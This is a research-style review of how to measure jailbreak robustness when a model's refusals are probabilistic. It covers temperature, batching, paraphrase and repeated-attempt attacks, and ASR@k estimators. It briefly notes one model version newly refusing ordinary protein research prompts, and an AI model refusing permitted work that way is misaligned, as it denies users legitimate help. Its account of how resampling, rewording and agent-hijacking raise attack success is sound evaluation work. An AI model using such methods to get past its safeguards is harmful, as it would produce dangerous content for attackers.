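# Measuring jailbreak robustness when a model's refusal is a matter of probability

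## What does it mean to say that a refusal is probabilistic?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies that release these models train them to decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or stealing an identity. A response that declines a request is called a refusal. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would ordinarily refuse. Known jailbreaks include rewording or encoding the request, adding character strings found by automated search, changing the settings under which the model runs, and simply asking again.

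A model usually samples its response to a given input from a range of possible responses, so repeating a refused request can work. The model may refuse a request nineteen times and answer it on the twentieth. A single refusal therefore gives a tester little idea of how the model would respond to the next nineteen attempts.

### How a model arrives at a refusal

A model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then selects one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text as input.

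The formula includes a setting called temperature (T). If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. Raising T makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the highest-scoring token. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, the top token has a probability of 63.7% and the bottom one 1.9%. These become 86.9% and about 0.1% at T = 0.5, and 45.3% and 7.9% at T = 2. If the first three tokens each opened a refusal and the fourth opened an answer, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 would by itself increase the chance of an answer from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most systems simply take the highest-scoring token every time, which researchers call greedy decoding.

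Whether a model refuses depends far more on the opening tokens of its response than on the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the token probabilities of Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training, and found that the differences were concentrated in the first few tokens of the response. Even a model with no safety training tends to continue safely if its response begins with the words of a refusal. A later result from Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, fits this account. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 prompts from a harmful set, and 87 of those refusals began with the same four words, "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43% of responses to the prompts it had refused departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. These departures did not always mean that the model complied,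 since about half of those responses still declined in other recognisable words.

Before a model generates any tokens, it already leans strongly towards refusing or answering. Howard and colleagues could predict from a model's internal state at the end of the prompt whether it would refuse under greedy decoding, and the prediction was close to perfect on all seven models they tested. The prompt therefore sets the probability of refusal, and the first few sampled tokens usually determine whether the model refuses.

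Reasoning models complicate this because they write out a long chain of thought before the response, so chance can affect the outcome at many more points. For *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) took 1,946 prompts and four open models, generated five chains of thought per prompt, and sampled five responses from each chain. Responses that shared a chain agreed with one another much more than responses that shared only the prompt, so a good part of the decision happens during the reasoning. On prompts chosen because their outcomes varied a great deal, one small model's outcome was often settled by the end of its first sentence. In one case, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0 out of 1, over fifteen continuations each. The outcome was settled more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

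### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of randomness in refusals is sampling at a temperature above zero. Raising the temperature affects some prompts differently from others. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ran two Llama 2 models on 100 harmful prompts under 49 decoding settings, with 49 responses per prompt and setting. The average share of harmful answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the spread across prompts changed. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from a practically zero chance of success to a small positive one, which an attacker can exploit by trying repeatedly.

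Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation entirely. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines article by Horace He, explains that servers process many people's queries in batches, and that the order of addition changes with the size of the batch. The last digits of a token's score therefore depend on how busy the server is, and when two tokens are nearly tied, those digits determine which one the model outputs. In the article's test, a large Qwen model received one harmless prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, but at the next position 992 had one token and eight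 had another. With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the problem as a feature of production systems. Its effect on refusals appears to be small. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, re-ran 55 cases in which batching had seemed to change the verdict on a small model's response. Ordinary software reproduced 22 of the changes and batch-independent software reproduced none, which is good evidence that batching caused them. After manual checking, however, Kadadekar estimated that real changes occurred in only about 0.16% of all the cases screened. One plausible reason for the low rate is that near-ties can fall anywhere in a response, and in He's experiment the texts diverged long after a refusal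 would have appeared.

Wording matters more, because the attacker controls it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 finding by Hughes and colleagues that success rises steeply with the number of reworded attempts, even when the changes are trivial edits to individual characters. Each variant is a slightly different input, so the odds of a refusal are slightly different too. A model at temperature 0 on perfectly repeatable software always gives the same response to the same text, but an attacker who picks a new variant at random each time still draws from a range of responses.

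Most commercial systems also place separate filters around the model. Howard and colleagues describe classifiers that screen a prompt before it reaches the model, and others that score the response as it is generated and can stop it partway. Even a filter that always classifies the same text the same way will stop some attempts and not others, because the text varies between attempts. If the model answers a request on one attempt in ten, and the output filter misses one in ten of those answers, the probabilities multiply and an attempt succeeds 1% of the time.

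### Requests, attempts and p

A request is one harmful thing that an attacker wants from the model, however the attacker words it. An attempt consists of one query to the model, one response, and one verdict from a judge on whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt on a given request succeeds while the model, its settings and the attack stay fixed.

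Feng and colleagues formalise an attempt as a chain in which the attack produces a prompt, the model responds to it, and the judge returns 1 or 0. They treat each request as having its own constant probability p that the judge returns 1, and they treat attempts on the same request as independent. p therefore depends on the attack and the judge as well as the model, so a stricter judge or a clumsier attack lowers p even if the model stays the same. If the attack rewords the request each time, p is an average over all the wordings it might produce.

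The attack success rate, or ASR, is the fraction of requests that count as successful under a stated rule for combining attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the figure usually measures the share of the attacker's goals that were met, not the share of attacks that succeeded. An ASR is hard to interpret without the rule, since 40% may mean that 40 requests in 100 succeeded on the only attempt made, or that 40 in 100 succeeded at least once in fifty attempts.

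A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many harmful requests without the attacker having to rebuild it for each one. It raises p for many requests at once, whereas an attacker who only repeats a request has to start over with each new one.

### A list of refusals or a set of probabilities

Much safety testing has relied on the often unstated assumption that a model refuses a fixed set of requests and answers all others. Under this assumption, testing each request once is enough, and making a model safer means adding requests to the set it refuses.

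The alternative attaches a probability, p, to every request. The fixed list is the special case in which every p is exactly 0 or 1, and for many requests it is a reasonable approximation. It fails for requests in between, such as one with p = 20%, which passes a single test four times in five. Such requests are common enough to matter. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) saw the verdict change on 18–28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, when only the random seed and temperature varied.

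Very small probabilities also matter when usage is large. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given query produces some target behaviour its elicitation probability, and warns that a model can look safe in a small trial and still fail when it handles billions of requests. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query will almost certainly not appear in a thousand tests, but it would occur about a thousand times in a billion queries.

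For a single request, the effect of repetition follows from p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 1%, a single attempt succeeds one time in a hundred, and most people would call that a robust refusal. But the chance that 90 attempts all fail is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%, so an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. (Multiplying 90 by 1% gives 0.9, the average number of successes. The chance of at least one success is lower because some runs of 90 contain two or more.) That chance reaches 50% at 69 attempts and 98% at 392. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a published attack that sampled that many responses per prompt.

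| p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 59.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that p is constant and that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account the provider closes after the tenth attempt will do worse. The formula also applies to only one request at a time. Using the average p for a set of requests gives the wrong answer when p differs between them.

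A robustness report might give any of three quantities. Success per attempt is the chance that one try at a request works, averaged over the requests tested. The any-success rate, ASR@k, is the fraction of requests on which at least one of k attempts works. The expected effort per success is the average number of attempts, or amount of money or time, an attacker needs to get one harmful answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average.

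These quantities can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A always answers 5 requests out of 100 and never answers the other 95, while model B has a 1% chance of answering each of the 100 on any attempt. B looks five times safer per attempt, with a rate of 1% against A's 5%. But if each request is tried up to 90 times, A still answers only 5% of the requests, while B answers about 60% at least once. Getting an answer from B takes an average of 100 attempts for any request, whereas A answers five requests on the first attempt and the rest never, however many attempts are made.

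## How often does a model change its answer to the same request?

A model's answer to a request can change when someone resends the same words, rewords the request, or runs the model under different settings. Studies of inconsistent refusals often vary two of these at once, which makes their figures easy to misread. An attacker who resends the same text relies only on the randomness of sampling, while one who rewords it also exploits the model's sensitivity to wording. The company running the model often controls settings such as temperature, and the attacker may not be able to change them.

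### Sending the same words again

Larsen ran the most direct test, published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. It covered four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) and 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of the temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. A seed is the number that starts off the random choices. A judge model then labelled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

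The label changed at least once in 20 responses for 18% of requests on Gemma 3 and for 26–28% on the other three models. Those figures mix resampling with changes of temperature. Holding the temperature fixed and varying only the seed gives lower ones:

| Share of requests whose label changed across five seeds | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
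| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| T = 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The measured share of requests that get both refusals and compliance depends on the number of attempts as well as on the model. If a request succeeds on 5% of attempts, five attempts have only a 23% chance of showing both outcomes, and twenty have a 64% chance. Testing each request five times will therefore show only refusals for most requests that succeed this rarely.

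The shares also depend on how partial answers are labeled, because many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label over the 20 responses, but this falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Some of the instability came from requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Larsen's definition counts a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label, which was true of 89% of the 112 requests related to copyright and none of the 15 about self-harm.

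For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also estimated how many tests a request needs. Larsen treated the majority label among the 20 responses as correct, then checked how often a smaller sample gave the same label. One response matched the majority for 92.5% of requests, three responses for 95.1%, and ten for 97.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples come from the same 20 responses, so a sample of ten makes up half of the set it is compared with.

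The majority label is also a poor standard for security. By that label, a request that the model answered 3 times in 20 counts as refused, and a tester who sees one refusal has classified it correctly. But if 3 in 20 is the true rate, an attacker who tries ten times has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

Evidence on large commercial models is thinner, and most of it concerns requests that are not clearly harmful. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts to six commercial models at the providers' default settings (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Leaving out the harmful set, Jordan then sent each refused prompt to the same model four more times. The share of these prompts that drew both refusals and answers was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.0% for GPT-5 mini, 10.1% for Claude Opus 5, 11.0% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and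 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Jordan used two judge models and, for these figures, left out responses on which they disagreed. Counting every disputed response as a non-refusal instead raises the share to between 22% and 35% for every model. The judges disagreed mostly about borderline responses, which matter most when measuring inconsistency. Jordan therefore treats the shares as order-of-magnitude estimates and advises against using them to rank the models.

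The best recent evidence on clearly harmful requests comes from a small biology set. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent each of 15 such requests to 19 models five times in May 2026, at a temperature of 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times: GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 and four versions of Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 72 times and Qwen3 Next 80B refused 36 times. All the Claude refusals came from a filter that blocked the exchange, so they show that the filter was consistent but not what the model would have written.

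### Is temperature 0 the safest setting?

All four of Larsen's models were most consistent at temperature 0, and other studies also found that verdicts rarely change at that setting. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), an evaluation of encoded requests, reports that only 12–58% of responses were identical from one run to the next under greedy decoding, but the verdict changed in 1.0–4.3% of cases. Kadadekar varied how a server batches queries and saw verdicts change in 0–2.4% of cases across 15 models.

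Even these small figures include mistakes by the judge. Kadadekar checked 63 apparent changes by hand and confirmed only 17. The rest were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a change. Larsen found 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 had given five identical responses at temperature 0. The judge, which was sampling at a temperature above zero, gave mixed labels to the responses for 9 of these requests.

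Across Kadadekar's 15 models, 159 answers became refusals and 81 refusals became answers. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the two kinds of change almost cancelled out. A model's overall refusal rate can therefore stay the same from one run to the next even when it refuses different requests.

A model can be consistent without being safe. Gemma 3 was the most consistent of Larsen's models but refused the smallest share of harmful requests (78.5%). Qwen 3 refused the most (92.5%), but its label changed on a larger share of requests than any other model's. In the biology test by Weidener and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently failed to refuse, each refusing only once in 75 trials. If a model's most likely response to a request is a harmful answer, greedy decoding (temperature 0) will produce that answer almost every time. Larsen's lowest rate of full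 compliance, 3.0%, came at temperature 1.0, though this may be because the models wrote less coherent text at that setting.

Very high temperatures weaken refusals. Howard and colleagues took the prompts that seven open models refused under greedy decoding and drew ten responses to each at a temperature of 2, twice Larsen's maximum. They excluded very unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent. On average, 91.9% of the responses were still refusals. But for 14.5–38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was a coherent non-refusal. These percentages are not attack success rates, because some of the refused prompts were harmless and a response can avoid refusing without giving harmful help.

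If every response had the same 8.1% chance of not being a refusal, 57% of prompts would get at least one non-refusal in ten responses. The observed shares are lower, which suggests that non-refusals cluster on certain prompts, though how the researchers handled incoherent text may explain part of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues saw similar unevenness when they raised the temperature of Llama 2 models.

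### Changing the words

A model at temperature 0 may refuse the same text every time and still answer a paraphrase of it. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested for this in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* by running nine models at temperature 0 on about 10,000 harmless prompts, made up of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. Because sampling was fixed, nearly all the disagreement between paraphrases must come from the wording. Llama 2 13B refused 62% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 2%.

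For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They then used the model's token probabilities and other internal signals to score how differently it processed the refused and accepted texts. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals passed the threshold for severe inconsistency, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The score is an indirect measure because it does not count requests that a model refused in one wording and answered in another. The researchers also identified refusals crudely, by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't".

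*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested whether models that had refused a harmful request would comply with a variant of it. The requests were for material such as ransomware notes and malicious code; GPT-4o had refused 65 of them and GPT-4.1 had refused 66. Each model then received 25 variants of each request it had refused, and Heverin labelled the responses by hand. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. Even so, GPT-4o complied partly or fully with at least one variant for 27.7% of the original requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%.

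All 71 successes on GPT-4o fell on 18 requests, a minority of those tested. If every variant had the same 4.4% chance of working, 25 variants would have produced at least one success on about 67% of the requests. The type of material requested mattered more than the style of rewording. Variants asking for the text of ransomware notes worked 16% of the time on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, while variants asking for malware code never worked on either.

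Heverin's figures probably overstate the effect of wording alone. Some variants asked for a more general or less practical description, so the model may have been answering a milder request. The experiment also lacked a comparison group in which each model received the original wording 25 times, so it is impossible to tell how many of the successes would have come from simply resending the original request.

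GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now several generations old, and there appears to be no direct replication on current models. The closest experiment, in Gondil's *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), used 300 requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 gave the same outcome for all three wordings on 87–89% of the requests, and GPT-5.2 on 75%. Each model answered each wording only once, so these figures also combine the effects of wording and sampling.

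Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, did separate the two on newer models, although they studied gambling choices and not refusals. They offered four models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble worth 10 game tokens on average. From 50 repeats of each choice at a temperature of 1, they estimated the sure payment that each model valued as highly as the gamble. With the wording unchanged, the standard deviation of this estimate was 0.31 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and below 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rephrasing the question shifted the estimate by up to 0.86 tokens for Opus 5, even without the most divergent fifth of the variants, and by almost nothing for the others. (The paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its figures measure spread, so they mean the opposite.)

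Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models have become more consistent at this task because they are more likely to calculate the expected payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. Deciding whether to refuse doesn't involve a calculation like this, so the result is weak evidence that refusals have become equally stable.

### Changing the settings or the conversation

An operator usually places standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models, using 36 biology research prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A refusal rate measured under one operator's instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model refuses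 in another company's product. Weidener and colleagues attribute Claude's stability to the provider's whole system, which may include filters that work independently of the model.

A new version of a model can change its refusals much more than resampling does. Weidener and colleagues gave three versions of Claude Opus the same 141 research prompts, five times each. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, the outcome differed in only 6 of 703 matched trials. Version 4.7 then refused in 112 trials where 4.6 had not, and 4.6 had refused in only one trial where 4.7 did not. Almost all the newly refused prompts concerned ordinary human proteins with no biosecurity flag.

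A model's answer can also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Jordan put 60 questions to nine models, each asking for a critical opinion about a type of institution. In a new conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered 29% of the time. When it had first received a more extreme version of the question, which it usually declined, it answered the original 66% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same change reduced the rate from 25% to 2%. With refused prompts from public test sets, none of the six models tested became significantly more likely to answer. Still, because earlier messages can change the answer, a tester who wants independent attempts should start a new conversation for each one.

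### What remains unknown about current frontier systems

Outsiders who test a commercial system often cannot tell which of these has changed between two attempts. Eight of the nine model names that Jordan used did not refer to a fixed version, so providers could replace the models behind them at any time. Filters add to the uncertainty. Of the prompts that Claude Opus 5 did not answer in Jordan's first pass, a provider's filter stopped 794 and the model declined 790. Repeating a blocked prompt tests the filter, while repeating a declined one mostly tests the model, so a retry could be much more likely to get an answer in one group than in the other.

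Users may also be unable to control the sampling. Mikaelson and colleagues could not switch off reasoning on several frontier models, and Yamaguchi and colleagues had already found that much of the randomness in whether a model refuses can arise during reasoning. Providers could also treat refusals differently from other text. Howard and colleagues propose first checking whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. If so, the system returns that refusal, and otherwise it samples normally. At a temperature of 2, this raised the share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. A tester who raised the temperature on such a system would see more varied answers but almost unchanged refusals, and could wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect on the model's refusals.

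The largest gap in the evidence concerns harmful requests. Larsen's 20 responses per request come from models with at most 12 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier systems. Jordan repeated prompts on frontier models but left out the harmful ones. Weidener and colleagues tested only 15 harmful requests, with five attempts at each. A model with a 1% chance of complying on each attempt would still refuse all 75 times in 47% of such tests.

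## What do the different success rates measure?

Testing a model repeatedly on each of 100 requests gives 100 estimates of p. Published results usually reduce these to one attack success rate. There are three common ways to do this, each averaging a different quantity over the requests, so correct calculations can give 2%, 87% or almost zero for the same model.

### Three averages of the same probabilities

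The per-attempt rate is the average of p. The any-success rate, ASR@k, is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. The all-success rate is the average of p^k, the chance that every one of k attempts works. When k = 1, the three rates are identical.

The per-attempt rate is the right measure for a casual user, who asks once and gives up after a refusal. The any-success rate is the right measure for a persistent attacker, who needs only one answer and doesn't mind how many refusals come first. The all-success rate is the right measure for an attacker who needs a technique that works every time, perhaps because a program sends the model's responses to victims unchecked.

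In a new pair of models that a single-attempt test cannot tell apart, model A has p = 2% on each of 100 requests, and model B has p = 100% on two of those requests and 0% on the other 98.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt rate | 2% | 2% |
| ASR@10 | 18% | 2% |
| ASR@100 | 87% | 2% |
| All-success rate, 10 attempts | about 0 | 2% |

A persistent attacker can get model A to comply with almost any request, but can get model B to comply with only two. Someone who needs the same request to work ten times in a row can rely on B for those two requests, but can't rely on A for any. A third model that complies with ten requests 20% of the time and always refuses the rest would also have a per-attempt rate of 2%, but its ASR@100 would be 10%.

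The any-success rate depends on how p is spread across requests, because each further increase in p adds less to the chance of at least one success. Suppose two requests each have p = 2%. Over 100 attempts, each has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If p rises to 4% for one request and falls to 0 for the other, their average per-attempt rate stays the same, but their chances become 98% and 0, so ASR@100 falls from 87% to 49%. The all-success rate over 10 attempts rises instead, because doubling p multiplies p¹⁰ by 1,024, which more than offsets the loss from the other request.

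A per-attempt rate r therefore limits the other two rates. If every request has the same p, ASR@k takes its highest possible value, 1 − (1 − r)^k, and the all-success rate takes its lowest, r^k. If every p is 0 or 1, both rates equal r, which is the lowest possible ASR@k and the highest possible all-success rate.

Real systems fall between these limits. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) planted malicious instructions in the data read by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with software tools. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt and 80% of the time when the attacker had 25 attempts. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, practically all of them would have worked at least once in 25 attempts, but about a fifth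 never did. An attack with p = 10% would fail 25 times in a row only 7% of the time, so most of that fifth probably had a much lower p.

The all-success rate comes from tests of ordinary competence, where the customer wants consistency. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as pass^k for customer service agents. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If the chance of success had been 61% for every task, the second figure would have been 2%. Most of the 25% comes from tasks that the model was nearly certain to complete.

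Security researchers had encountered the difference between A and B before chatbots were common. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied a defence for image classifiers that adds random noise to copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on what it shows. They built a second version that reused the same noise every time. The two versions should have the same average accuracy on a single attempt. When an attacker kept resubmitting the same pictures, accuracy fell with each attempt for the random version but not for the fixed one. The researchers call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The finding applies more narrowly to language models, because an attacker can also reword the request.

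### Estimating ASR@k from a limited number of tests

A tester can't observe p directly and has to work from the number of attempts on a request, n, and the number of successes, c. The simplest way to estimate ASR@k is to make exactly k attempts and record whether any worked. This estimate is right on average, but it can vary a lot between runs because each request contributes only a yes or a no.

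A steadier method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. They counted a programming problem as solved if any of k generated programs passed its tests, a measure that Kulal and colleagues had used in 2019 and that the field calls pass@k. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and estimated the rate for any k up to 100 as

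1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n already made would all be failures. Suppose 2 of 100 attempts succeeded and k = 10. The first pick is a failure with probability 98/100, the second with probability 97/99, and so on down to 89/91. Multiplying these gives 80.9%, so the estimate is 19.1%. If there are fewer than k failures, any k picks must include a success and the estimate is 100%. The average of these estimates over all requests is the estimate of ASR@k.

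The formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. Chen and colleagues prove this algebraically. It holds because each group of k attempts has a (1 − p)^k chance of containing only failures, and the formula averages over every possible group of k.

Estimating p as c/n and putting that into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low an answer on average. Suppose p = 50% and the tester makes two attempts to estimate the chance of at least one success in two, which is 75%. Neither attempt works a quarter of the time, exactly one works half the time, and both work a quarter of the time. The estimates in these cases are 0, 75% and 100%, for an average of 62.5%. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0, 100% and 100%, for an average of 75%.

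Diminishing returns cause this error too, because overestimating p raises the answer by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. The error can be large when p is small. With p = 1% and 100 attempts, the true ASR@100 is 63%, but the shortcut averages about 47%. Chen and colleagues found that some gap remains even when n is more than five times k. A tester using the shortcut could therefore make a model look more vulnerable just by running more attempts.

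Putting the whole test set's average success rate into the formula tends to produce the opposite error, an overestimate. It would give model B an ASR@100 of 87%, when the true figure is 2%.

The estimate also requires n to be at least k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper about training models to succeed within k attempts, uses a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov to prove that no unbiased estimate exists when n is less than k. Whatever rule a tester uses to turn c into an estimate, the average result is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, because the probability of each possible c is such a polynomial. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^k, has degree k. With one attempt and k = 2, for example, any estimate averages out to a straight line in p, while the target is the curve 2p − p². Estimating the success rate for more attempts than were tested therefore requires an assumption about how p varies.

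*Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on coding agents, adds that the n attempts must be independent draws from the same distribution, which rules out an attack that adjusts each attempt based on the last one. A tester can meet this requirement by running the whole attack several times from the start and counting each run as one trial. Stopping at the first success is also a problem, because the tester doesn't learn what c would have been over all n attempts.

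The same counts give an unbiased estimate of the all-success rate. Yao and colleagues use C(c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would all be successes.

### A best-of-392 rate compared with a single-shot rate

Papers on jailbreaks often call all of these quantities "attack success rate", and some have compared one kind with another. Chouldechova and colleagues analyse such comparisons using the statistical distinction between an estimand, the quantity someone wants to know, and an estimate, the number a test produces. For jailbreaks, the estimand is a probability defined by a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make and how often, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's information and resources. The definition also needs a rule for combining attempts.

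Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The quantities being estimated must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the tests must measure them accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

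Their first example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The paper's own attack, which varied the model's decoding settings, scored 89%. A well-known attack that searches automatically for characters to add to the prompt scored 31%. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted it. For the other attack, they ran the search for 500 steps, then generated one response using only the final string.

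The 89% is thus close to an ASR@392, while the 31% is a single-shot rate. For a request with p = 1%, making 392 attempts instead of one raises the chance of success from 1% to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given the second attack 392 attempts as well, using strings from earlier steps of its search. Without such a test, we can't tell from the two figures which attack works better.

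They then reran the experiment with enough responses to calculate both rates at every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-shot rate stayed near 20% at most settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature and with the range of tokens the decoder could sample from.

The spread of p across requests explains how the any-success rate could rise while the average success rate hardly moved. If a higher temperature lowers p from 60% to 30% for one request, that request will still almost certainly succeed at least once in 49 attempts. If it raises p from 0 to 3% for another, that request's chance of succeeding at least once rises from 0 to 78%. Such losses and gains can cancel in the average of p, but the gains raise the any-success rate far more than the losses lower it. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar effect in code generation, where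 the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with 100.

The pattern was less clear on Llama 2 7B Chat, where the single-shot success rate also rose noticeably with temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues still conclude that the decoding settings did not raise success by themselves, and that the increase came from combining highly random settings with a best-of-many rule. Their conclusion is a fair objection to any claim that those settings make a single attempt more likely to work, but a persistent attacker who could choose the temperature would still have good reason to raise it.

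The last example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a 2024 comparison by Chu and colleagues of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. A method succeeded on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked. For the baseline, Chu and colleagues sent each plain request only once, and Llama 2 7B Chat answered 31% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, with a margin of error of 4 points, and most had scored below 60%.

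So on this model, simply asking again did better than most of the jailbreaks and nearly as well as the best. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different judges. Many of the requests were also mild. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would have clearly broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. The 83% is better evidence of how much a counting rule can raise a score than of how dangerous the model was. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-k rate for a new attack should show that it beats k plain repetitions.

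The same label can refer to different success rates. Chu and colleagues used "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, while another paper tested many prompt templates and used the term for the success rate of the single best one. If one template works on half the requests and another works on the other half, the rate is 100% under the first definition and 50% under the second.

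Plain repetition also works on models newer than Llama 2, which dates from 2023. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to five small open models. They took one response to each request under greedy decoding, then 10,000 at a temperature of 1.

| Share of requests with a harmful response | One greedy response | At least one in 10,000 |
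|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
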